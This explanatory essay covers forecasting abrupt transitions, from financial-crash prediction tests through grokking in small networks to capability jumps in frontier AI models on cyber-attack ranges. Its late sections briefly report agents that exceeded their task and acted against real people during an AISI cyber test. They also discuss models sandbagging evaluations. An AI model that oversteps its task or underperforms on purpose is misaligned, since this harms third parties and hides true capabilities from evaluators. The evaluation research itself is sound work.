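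Proponents reduce this freedom by accepting only values of α and ω within the ranges found before earlier crashes. *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model* (2010) examined 11 crashes of the Hang Seng index in Hong Kong between 1970 and 2008, and the fitted values lay within those ranges for only seven. The researchers point out that proponents rarely test goodness of fit, and found that the theory implies that the price is always expected to rise, a condition that early published fits did not impose. In 2006, Chang and Feigenbaum compared the model with a random walk, using US share prices before the 1987 crash, and found that the prices contained almost no information about the frequency of the oscillations.

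Proponents also counted false alarms. In *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, Sornette and Johansen fitted the Hang Seng in segments of about 18 months over two decades and reported five to seven correct predictions and two to four false alarms, depending on how they classified doubtful cases. In *Predictability of large future changes in major financial indices*, Sornette and Zhou trained an alarm index on the Hong Kong crashes of 1987 and 1997. It peaked before those two crashes and five others, and gave six false alarms and three unclear peaks.

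### Forecasts sealed in advance

These tests were all retrospective. Laloux and colleagues mentioned two crash predictions published in advance, one of which came true. Sornette had another success in 2009, but MIT Technology Review (2010) recalled its earlier objections that he might publicise only the predictions that came true, adjust them as the date approached, or trigger the crashes by predicting them.

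In *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009) addressed all three objections. They kept each forecast document secret so that nobody could trade on it, and published its digital fingerprint, a string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. Six months later they released the documents, so anyone could check them against the fingerprints. They also promised to report every forecast, successful or not.

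The first round covered four assets. The windows below are the periods in which the group gave the bubble a 60% probability of ending.

| Asset | Window | What happened | The group's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian share index | 27 Oct – 29 Nov 2009 | Growth stopped in the window; the largest fall, 11% in 30 days, came later | Success |
| European corporate bonds | 27 Oct 2009 – 16 Jan 2010 | Growth slowed from 20% to 9% a year before the forecast; no fall above 0.7% afterwards | The bubble had already ended |
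| Gold | 5 Nov 2009 – 25 Feb 2010 | A fall of 13% in 68 days | Success |
| Cotton | 31 Dec 2009 – 16 Mar 2010 | A fall of 12% in 32 days, then a strong rebound | Partial success or failure |

The group fixed its forecasts in advance but did not define success, which left a lot of room for interpretation. It acknowledged that it would have preferred to state a definition. Gold set a new record in May 2010, within days of the group's evaluation, and in 2011 it traded above $1,900 an ounce, far above its price in the forecast window. A 13% dip during such a rise is hard to call the end of a bubble. Silvio Borner, an economist at the University of Basel, told Swissinfo that Sornette may have gone too far in interpreting the results.

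In the second round, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2010), in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, identified seven bubbles and gave end dates for four. In the third, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010), in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, named 27 bubbles and gave windows for 25, using data up to 10 November 2010. They later gave each forecast a "somewhat subjective" score of 1, 0 or −1. Fifteen of the 25 windows scored 1, five scored 0 and three scored −1. The other two scores are missing from the table.

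At least 20 of the 25 assets had a major correction within three days of 10 November, so most of the 15 hits reflect one event that affected shares, commodities and currencies together, and they are not independent successes. Among the four assets clearly outside that correction, one forecast scored 1, one scored 0 and two scored −1. In 23 of the 25 cases, the wider 90% window had already opened by 10 November, so most of the forecasts in effect predicted that the bubble would end around the time they were made. Cotton scored 1 both for the existence of the bubble and for its end. Its price fell sharply in November, but by March 2011, before the group opened the forecasts, it had climbed above $2 a pound, well above its level before the fall.

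The group aimed to beat chance but did not calculate what chance would achieve. If an asset has three falls of the relevant size a year, at random times, a 40-day window will contain the start of at least one in 28% of cases. A random forecast for 25 assets that fall together could score 25 hits or none. The experiment solved the problem of selective publication, but showing whether the method works would have taken many more rounds, spread over years.

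### Base rates for booms, countries and credit

A simpler approach is to find every boom of a given size and count how many ended in a crash. Greenwood, Shleifer and You did this for US industries since the 1920s in *Bubbles for Fama* (2019). The title refers to the economist Eugene Fama, who doubts that anyone can identify bubbles in advance. They found 40 cases in which an industry's shares had at least doubled in two years, both in absolute terms and relative to the market. In 21 of these, prices fell by at least 40% within the next two years.

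The risk of a crash increased with the size of the run-up, from about 20% after a gain of 50% relative to the market to about 80% after a gain of 150%. Average returns after a run-up were still not unusually low, because industries that did not crash often kept rising. Fama was right that a boom alone does not predict poor returns, but it does predict a higher risk of a crash. Several industries boomed together in the late 1990s, so the study has fewer than 40 independent cases. It still provides a baseline for bubble models, because a rule that predicts a crash after every doubling in price would be right about half the time.

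Comparisons between countries gave less encouraging results. Rose and Spiegel tested more than 60 possible causes of the 2008 crisis across 107 countries, including rising house and share prices, bank regulation and foreign debt. They could not link most of the commonly cited causes to how badly each country suffered. They asked only where the crisis would be worst, whereas a real warning system would also have to predict when it would happen. One explanation is that the crisis spread through trade and finance, so a country's own weaknesses mattered less than its connections to others.

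Central banks use a slower indicator, the credit gap, which measures how far private debt as a share of national income is above its long-run trend. Under Basel III, supervisors use it as a guide to how much extra capital to require of banks, starting at a gap of 2 percentage points and reaching the maximum at 10. In tests by researchers at the Bank for International Settlements, which developed the indicator, its AUC for predicting banking crises was roughly 0.8.

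An indicator with that AUC, set to catch two thirds of crises, would typically give a false alarm in about 22% of other years. If one year in ten falls within the three years before a crisis, about 25% of alarms would fall in those years. The gap is also less reliable in real time than in retrospective tests. Edge and Meisenzahl found in 2011 that later revisions to the US gap were as large as the gap itself, mainly because the trend at the end of a series changes as new data arrive.

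### When people act on the forecast

Suppose a share costs $100 and everyone believes a forecast that it will fall to $80 in June. Nobody would want to hold it at $100 at the end of May, so its owners sell in May. Others foresee this and sell in April. If everyone can sell, the price drops to about $80 as soon as the forecast appears. The crash comes early, so the June forecast is wrong even though it caused the fall. If the central bank reacts to the forecast by supporting the market, there may be no crash.

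Economists use the term reflexivity when beliefs about a system change the system. Diks and colleagues describe market participants as "atoms that can think", and suggest that the ability to detect an approaching crisis could trigger a panic and bring the crisis forward. Reflexivity could also weaken a statistical signal over time, because traders who learn that rising variance precedes crashes will start to sell when variance rises.

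Publishing a forecast can change what a market does, but it does not change whether an earthquake happens. The Parkfield forecast changed where researchers put their instruments, but not the stress in the fault. Evacuating a city before a predicted earthquake can reduce deaths without affecting the earthquake itself. Seismologists can therefore publish a forecast and test it at the same time. In a market, testing a published forecast is a different experiment from testing a secret one, because publication can affect the outcome. Sealing the forecast removes this effect, but then nobody can use the warning.

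Reflexivity does not rule out undated forecasts of risk. If the same share has a 10% chance of falling by 20% in June, the expected loss is only $2. The price might drop to about $98, or investors might keep holding the share in return for a slightly higher expected gain. The risk can remain after everyone knows about it, as the imitation theory behind the log-periodic formula also assumes. Greenwood and colleagues' results fit this picture, because an investor who sold every industry after a run-up would have avoided 21 crashes but missed further gains in many of the other 19.

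A forecast of risk can change the outcome if the authorities act on it. If supervisors require banks to hold more capital when the credit gap is high, and this prevents a banking crisis, the record will contain an alarm with no crisis after it. A researcher who counts that alarm as a false positive will underestimate the indicator's accuracy, and the more effective the extra capital is, the larger the error. Correcting for this would require comparing countries with similar credit gaps where supervisors acted with those where they did not.

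## Training experiments: abrupt learning in small neural networks

Researchers can repeat a neural network's training as often as they like, and the network does not react to forecasts, whereas market analysts have only a few crashes to study and a published forecast can change the next one. Training changes a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. These steps are meant to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answers are on a set of training examples. Test accuracy is the share of correct answers on examples not used in training.

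### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found in *Grokking* that small networks can go from guessing to perfect test accuracy long after they have learned their training examples. A common task in this research is addition modulo a prime number, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 55 + 71 gives 13.

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes typical runs of small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, trained on a fifth of the 9,409 possible additions modulo 97. After about 500 steps, the networks got every training example right. Test accuracy stayed near chance for thousands of steps and reached 99% at step 14,360 on average. Both accuracy curves are nearly flat during the wait, so neither has a trend that would warn of the jump.

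The usual explanation involves weight decay, a rule that pulls every weight towards zero at each step. The network first memorises its examples. A general solution can produce the same answers with smaller weights, so weight decay gradually favours it. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network loses its general solution.

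Grokking also depends on the training setup. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on images, language and molecules, where it does not normally appear, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks.

### Measures from a finished network

Nanda and colleagues worked out how a trained network adds modulo 113, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). The network converts each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It then combines the angles of the two inputs with the identity

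cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. Each possible answer c gets a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

A single frequency gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the correct one. With k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbour 0.998. With k = 20, the neighbour scores only 0.44, but the answer 17 places away scores 0.998. Adding the scores from both frequencies gives 2 for the correct answer, 1.44 for its neighbour and 1.58 for the answer 17 places away. The network adds the scores from a few "key" frequencies, out of 56 possible ones.

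Nanda and colleagues used this finding to define two progress measures, which track the hidden growth of the general method. The restricted loss is the network's loss with every frequency except the key ones removed, and it shows how well the general method would do alone. The excluded loss is the loss with only the key frequencies removed, and it shows how well the network would do without the general method. Both measures changed continuously before test accuracy jumped.

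They divided training into three phases, which *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) lists as memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda explain in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that the jump comes during cleanup. The network has already built the general method by then, but until cleanup the memorised solution adds so much noise that this method barely affects the answers.

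The weights therefore changed gradually even though test accuracy changed suddenly. But the researchers could calculate the measures only after analyzing the finished network, and then applied them to saved copies from earlier in the run. A forecaster at step 5,000 of a new run would not know which frequencies would become the key ones. The measures show that a precursor trend existed, but not that anyone could have used it to forecast the change.

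### Learning parities

Barak and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied a task in which the input is a string of n bits and the answer is whether the number of ones among k secret positions is odd or even. With three secret positions out of 40, there are 9,880 possible combinations. A network that has identified only two of the three still does no better than guessing, because the third bit flips the answer half the time.

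Many types of network learned this task abruptly after a long plateau. One possible explanation was that training searches at random until it finds the right combination. This would be equivalent to a noise-induced transition, with a constant risk and nothing to detect beforehand. Barak and colleagues ruled out this explanation with a theoretical analysis. The average training step changes the weights on the secret positions slightly more than the others, so the right weights grow steadily while loss and accuracy show no improvement. As with modular addition, an analyst can see this growth only in the right weights, and finding them requires knowing the secret positions.

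### Abrupt drops in language models

Language models learn some skills abruptly too. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) links such drops to the learning of syntax. In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) trained BERT, an early language model, to fill in missing numbers in a table. The loss plateaued, then fell suddenly to near its lowest possible value, although the researchers had not changed any settings. Before the drop, the model just copied its masked input.

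*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) reports that attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the input, improves during loss plateaus. The models also tend to repeat themselves, and their internal states for different words become almost parallel. The repetition and near-parallel states also appeared early in the training of Pythia and OLMo, two families of language models with published copies saved during training.

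One well-studied example of abrupt learning in these models is induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If "Erhai" has been followed by "Lake" once, the model predicts "Lake" the next time "Erhai" comes up. This takes two components. A previous-token head adds information to each word about the word before it, and an induction head uses this information to find the word that followed "Erhai".

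*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) measured previous-token heads and the prediction of repeated random sequences in Pythia models. After about 1.07 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of training, the score for previous-token heads had already risen to about ten times its starting level, but the model predicted a repeated sequence hardly better than a new one. At the next saved copy, after about 2.1 billion tokens, repetition multiplied the probability of the correct token by about 16,000.

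Saved copies this far apart can make a change look more abrupt than it is. The second copy had twice as much training as the first, so the rise could have taken anywhere from a few steps to half of the second copy's training. The same caution applies to *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026), in which two internal measures of a Pythia model jumped between steps 256 and 512 while a third changed without a jump.

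### Alarms that don't need the mechanism

Several researchers have looked for signals that would work without knowing how a network works internally. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) tracked the curvature of the loss landscape, in which a network's weights are the position and its loss is the height. The test starts from the same weights and applies two batches of training examples in both orders. If the slope is the same everywhere, both orders lead to the same final weights. The distance between the two end points, scaled by the size of the steps, measures the curvature.

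Xu set an alarm to go off when this measure reached ten times its early level and a value of at least 20. In all 12 runs that generalised, across four arithmetic operations, the alarm came 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%. But the measure also grew 30- to 50-fold in two operations that the network never learned to generalise. It grew at least 500-fold in the successful runs, which makes the two groups easy to separate after training, but their curves overlapped early on. If all six unsuccessful runs also set off the alarm, a run that triggered it would be no more likely to generalise than the base rate of 12 in 18.

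Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, repeated the test on two other tasks, translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions and counting the depth of nested brackets. The alarm came before 11 of 12 transitions on the first task and 14 or 15 of 15 on the second (the text and the table differ). Xu reports no false positives among six control runs without weight decay, but by this Xu means that none of the controls generalised, not that none of them set off the alarm.

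The alarm also gives little information about timing. In three bracket runs that differed only in their random starting point, it always came at step 200, but the networks generalised at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. Xu finds that the lead time grows faster than the time to generalisation and considers this an advantage because slow runs get the longest warning. But the lead time is the time to generalisation minus the time of the alarm, so an alarm that always came at the same step would produce the same pattern. In the slowest runs, the alarm came within the first 5% of the time to generalisation, and a forecaster would have had to wait through the rest.

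Truong and colleagues used a different signal, the entropy of a network's internal states. They recorded the states for 512 examples and calculated the share p of the total variation along each of d independent directions. The entropy is the sum of −p log p over all directions, divided by log d. It is 1 if the variation is spread evenly and 0 if it all lies along one direction. The entropy fell from about 0.78 at the start to an average of 0.61 when the networks generalised.

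They report that the entropy crossed a threshold of 0.609 before generalisation in all ten runs. This does not fit their other figures, because the threshold is the average entropy at the moment of generalisation, and some runs generalised above it. In a repeat with five runs, three generalised above it. The result of ten out of ten belongs to a different rule, which gives a warning when the entropy drops by more than 0.05 within 1,000 steps. Those warnings came an average of 1,020 steps before generalisation. On a second task, combining permutations, this rule gave a warning in only five of ten runs.

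The entropy signal also produced a false positive. In a simpler type of network without attention, entropy fell to 0.15, far below the threshold, but test accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps. Truong and colleagues also fitted a formula to predict when a network would generalise. Its average error of about 4% applies to the last step before generalisation, when a forecast is no longer useful. For a typical point in a run, they report a 95% interval of about ±6,000 steps, which is wide for networks that generalise after 14,000 steps.

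Other proposed signals are less developed. Notsawo and colleagues, in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023), suggest that oscillations in the early training loss indicate whether a network will grok. One of their measures, called activity, is the variance of the loss. They note that a high learning rate (the size of each training step) also increases oscillations without leading to grokking. The signal in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) peaks roughly when generalisation begins, so it can date the transition but not forecast it.

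### Slowing down in training

The theory of critical slowing down describes a ball at rest in a valley that slowly changes shape. In training, the landscape stays the same and the ball is still rolling. A plateau may therefore be a slow drift across nearly flat ground rather than a stable state, in which case it lacks the flattening valley that the theory assumes.

Researchers have found slowing down near critical settings by comparing many networks. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, varied the weight decay. Below about 0.016, almost no network grokked within the time allowed. Above it, the waiting time T followed roughly

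T ∝ (weight decay − 0.0158)^(−0.757)

so it rises steeply near the threshold. It was 83 epochs (passes through the training data) at a weight decay of 2.0 and 1,090 at 0.1. *Glassy dynamics near the interpolation transition in deep recurrent networks* (2024) reports a similar slowdown in networks that learned chorales, as their width approached the smallest one that could reach a given loss. These results help a researcher choose settings, but weight decay and width stay fixed during a run, so neither result gives a warning within it.

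*Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) looked for slowing down at different stages of training by measuring how long a model's generated text takes to settle into a steady share of proper nouns. This time began to lengthen at around step 100, at the same stage as the model's transition rather than before it.

### Scoring forecasts on networks that cannot learn

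Howe tested forecasts more strictly, with fixed alarm rules, lead times and networks that could not acquire the skill. For induction, Howe trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random starting points. They acquired the skill between steps 5,650 and 7,400. An alarm based on the previous-token head went off a median of 975 steps before that. A 300-step forecast interval based on this alarm covered all 15 models held back for testing, while a constant forecast would have needed 1,750 steps to cover all 30. An alarm based on the loss ranked the models equally well but went off only 50 steps ahead, when the jump had practically begun.

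Howe then tested the rule, unchanged, on new models. The predicted interval contained the jump in 10 of 10 models in a wider design and in 9 of 10 in a new artificial language. But halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap between alarm and jump, so the fixed lead of 975 steps did not generalize. Howe replaced it with a proportional rule that puts the jump at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm, and the new interval contained the jump in 5 of 5 models in another new setting.

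The false-alarm rate depended on which networks served as controls. In ten models whose training text contained no repetition, the previous-token head never formed and the alarm never went off. Howe then designed a language in which the head is useful for another reason and blocked induction in ten models, all of which set off the alarm. A stricter rule, which also required the first signs of copying in the model's behaviour, gave no false alarms in either set and a median lead of 1,900 steps. Because each set had only ten models, the true false-alarm rate in each could still be as high as 26%.

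This forecast works because researchers already knew how induction develops. In grokking networks, Howe also tested a signal that requires no such knowledge. It appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it failed a test on new runs with criteria fixed in advance. It gave false alarms in networks that could not generalise, and was mostly detecting changes the experimenters had made to the training. In another set of runs, no forecaster could keep false alarms below 5%, because networks that had the right internal structure but could not generalise showed more apparent progress than networks that were about to generalise.

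The failure illustrates the selection problem that affects studies of collapsed systems. Verma cites at least eight indicators of grokking from 2026 alone, and researchers usually choose such indicators after looking at runs that generalised. This problem is easier to correct in training experiments than in lake or ice-core records, because anyone can train another hundred networks, including some that will fail to generalise.

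The large models that Howe examined cannot show whether an alarm distinguishes an early run from a late one, because all five sets of Pythia models acquired induction after the same amount of text and there is only one run for each configuration. Howe also forecast a named skill with a known precursor within one run, whereas the developer of a new generation of models may not know which skills to look for.

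## Successive AI models: which capability jumps could come without a precursor trend

Developers and regulators want to know what the next AI model will be able to do before anyone has trained it. They have a few dozen released models to go on, and the tasks used to test these have changed over time. Because the models are separate systems, not one system fluctuating around a stable state, an analyst can't measure how fast they recover from disturbances. The usual indicators of critical slowing down therefore don't apply, and the only possible warning is a precursor trend across earlier models.

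### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scores

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a task that requires such an ability, models perform at chance up to a certain size and much better beyond it, so nobody could predict the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models.

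In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument that all-or-nothing scores, such as exact match, jump while the probability a model gives each correct token improves smoothly. An answer of several tokens is an exact match only if every token is right, so the score behaves like the probability of one correct token raised to the power of the number of tokens. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) adds that such a curve looks like a jump when researchers sample it at only a few points.

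Later work showed that continuous scores do not remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested saved copies of models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. It measured accuracy and two continuous scores, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score (the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the truth). All three improved markedly only once the loss on ordinary text had dropped below a certain level. The loss could therefore serve as a warning, but only for someone who already knew that level, and the researchers found it from models that had passed it.

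Chance also affects whether and when a model learns a skill. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models trained on addition that differed only in their random seed. Their scores on numbers of lengths not seen in training fell into separate groups, even when the scoring was continuous. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that skills such as copying a string appeared abruptly, at points in training that varied with the starting weights. Larger models learned these skills earlier and in more of the runs.

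Suppose that 10% of small models, 50% of medium ones and 90% of large ones learn a skill. The average over many runs rises smoothly, but a developer usually trains one model of each size, and has an 81% chance of seeing a single jump from failure to success as size increases. The share of small models that learn the skill would be a precursor trend, but measuring it takes many runs.

This randomness is only analogous to a noise-induced transition. In the double well, shocks can cause a jump at any moment, and the risk stays constant. In these experiments, the randomness comes from the training run's seed, and larger models are more likely to learn the skill.

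*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute also depends on what a score shows about mastery of the task. For someone who wants to know whether a model can break into a company's network, the all-or-nothing score is the right one because it counts only complete break-ins, even if another score would have given more warning.

### A chain of 32 steps

Long tasks produce the same effect as long answers. Suppose a task has 32 steps, each step succeeds independently with the same probability, and one failure ends the attempt:

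| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing the task | Average number of steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 3.4% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 99% | 72% | 27.2 |

A tester who runs ten attempts and records only whether each one finishes the task would probably see no successes at 80% or 90%. But the average number of steps doubles between those two rows and keeps rising after that.

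The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built a task of this length. It simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports April 2026 results for two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

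Under the simple model, an average of 16 steps corresponds to 95.3% reliability per step and a 21% chance of finishing. Ten failures in a row, as Opus 4.6 had, would then happen about 9% of the time. An average of 22 steps corresponds to 97.6% reliability per step and a 46% chance of finishing, and three or fewer successes in ten attempts would happen about a quarter of the time. Both results fit the model reasonably well. On this reading, Mythos Preview only halved the failure rate per step, and the average number of steps was the precursor trend.

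Results on short tasks are consistent with this. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* reports that Mythos Preview solved more than 85% of AISI's "apprentice" challenges, which test isolated skills, and that several other models had broadly similar scores. Mythos Preview differed from them mainly on the long chain.

Real steps are not equally hard, though. If step 17 were the only difficult one, a model could average 16 steps and never finish, then finish almost every time once it had learned that step. The average would show no sign of this, but a record of where each attempt stopped would, because the attempts would pile up at one step instead of spreading out as they do when steps are equally hard. AISI saw something like this in a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial equipment. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the network's ordinary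 office systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer copy of the same model solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and the 32-step network in 6 of 10.

### A new training method

A trend fitted to older models contains no information about a method that none of them used. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer, appeared in late 2024. AISI measures a cyber time horizon, the length of task, in expert working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. In February 2026 it put the doubling time since the arrival of reasoning models at 4.7 months. This revision raised the growth forecast for one year ahead from a factor of 2.8 to a factor of 5.9.

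A new method can raise a model's abilities without changing the measure used as a precursor, so the choice of precursor matters. In late 2026, OpenAI proposed that the industry set limits on how capable models may become, based on perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives every next token a probability of 5%, its perplexity is 20. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies.

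Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the same weakness affects proposals to forecast abilities from the loss. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests finding the loss at which each class of ability tends to appear. That could work for abilities that come from predicting text better. For other abilities, the analyst would be tracking the wrong variable, like an ecologist who counts adult prey while the slow change takes place among the juveniles.

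Developers can try a new method on small models before using it on a large one, so the company may have a warning. Outsiders usually learn of the method when a model that uses it comes out.

### The same weights in a different harness

A model's score can also jump when its harness changes, even if its weights stay the same. A harness is the software that passes a model information, carries out its actions and manages its memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, scored by how few actions a player needs compared with a typical person. In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The provider's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories into summaries.

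| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, both belong to GPT-6 Astra and were published on the same day. The model scored higher in the provider's harness with reasoning off than in the standard harness with maximum reasoning.

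There was a warning before GPT-6 Astra launched. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining the reasoning and condensing the history raised the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, but ARC Prize's later measurements confirm that the effect is large. The team behind Strands Agents, an open-source software kit that includes a harness, reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. This figure needs an independent check, but if it is right, a weaker model than GPT-6 Astra already had most of the ability.

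Many news reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the higher score came from the provider's harness and the lower one from the standard harness. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a large jump.

A harness can have such a strong effect partly because it lets a model try again. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of succeeding at each of 32 steps and can tell when it has failed. One extra try per step raises its success rate per step to 96% and its chance of finishing from 0.08% to 27%. Two extra tries raise its chance of finishing to 77%. A larger budget works the same way. AISI found that models completed more steps of its simulated attack the more tokens they could use, up to the highest budget it tested. Warning of this kind of jump comes from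 testing existing models with the best harness and the largest budget available, since a low score in a plain harness does not show that the ability is missing.

### Gaps between tests

A change that takes months looks sudden to someone who tests once a year. In the table of 32 steps, a tester who saw only the first and last rows would report a jump from practically zero to 72%, but would have had some warning if they had also seen the third row.

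Public records have such gaps because companies develop several models for each one they release. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main result, that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on an index of benchmarks (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). An earlier figure from Anthropic was 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes unreleased models.

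The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the trend looks different depending on whether unreleased models are included. With public models alone, one can argue that there was a single step up at Mythos and no other change in pace. With unreleased models included, the step looks more like part of a general acceleration. If this is right, the jump at Mythos had a precursor trend that only people inside Anthropic could see. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the published report, so outsiders cannot check the result.

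Tests can also stop for unrelated reasons. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents had exceeded their task and acted against real people during one of its cyber tests. It then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI resumed most testing around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). GPT-6 Astra came out during the pause.

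### Tests at their ceiling or floor

A test stops providing a trend once models pass nearly all of it. AISI's suite of narrow cyber tasks contains only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. Six successes on six tasks are compatible with a true success rate as low as 61% on tasks of that length, and they set no upper limit on the model's time horizon, which could be 12 hours or 100. AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a time horizon. However, results measured under this limit understate what the models can do.

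METR had the same problem with software tasks. In May 2026 it considered time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its task suite at the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which includes much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, puts GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months.

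A test's ceiling can create a false jump. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a horizon of 16 hours grows to 40 hours in less than five months. An analyst with only the old suite would see the horizon stop at 16 hours and then leap to 40 when the new suite arrived, although growth had been steady. Replacing a test before models reach its ceiling and running the old and new versions side by side for a while prevents this.

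A test that every model fails also gives no trend. No model solved any of AISI's expert-level challenges until April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview solved 73% of them. Models now score near zero on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. A count of useful designs will stay at zero until the first success, so it would be better for the staff to grade the failures too, to see whether they are improving. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, is harder to apply to such tasks because nobody can check the result automatically. Progress on coding may therefore be a poor guide to when judgement will improve.

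A model that deliberately underperformed on tests would also leave no precursor trend. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), researchers reviewed GPT-5's reasoning and considered it unlikely that the model was doing this.

### A smooth average and a failed forecast

Averages across many tests have changed much more smoothly than individual abilities. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index. The highest score on the index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 points a year that Epoch had estimated for the period since 2024.

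An index of many abilities should rise smoothly even if each ability arrives in a jump. Suppose an index counts 100 abilities, and models acquire them at random moments over 50 months. The index rises by about two points a month in a nearly straight line. Gaining an ability that matters for safety, such as breaking into a well-defended network, adds one point, and the line doesn't change beforehand. A smooth index is therefore good evidence about the overall pace, but it can't show when a particular ability will arrive.

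In AISI's cyber results, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded the earlier trends, which had doubling times of 8 and 4.7 months. The 4.7-month estimate had been stable, since leaving out any single model only moved it to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. In May 2026, AISI did not know whether the two results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. But on 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both models had solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2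 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the two models had 11 and 12 completed runs. According to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, AISI had already raised its forecasts repeatedly during 2026, and progress had still exceeded them.

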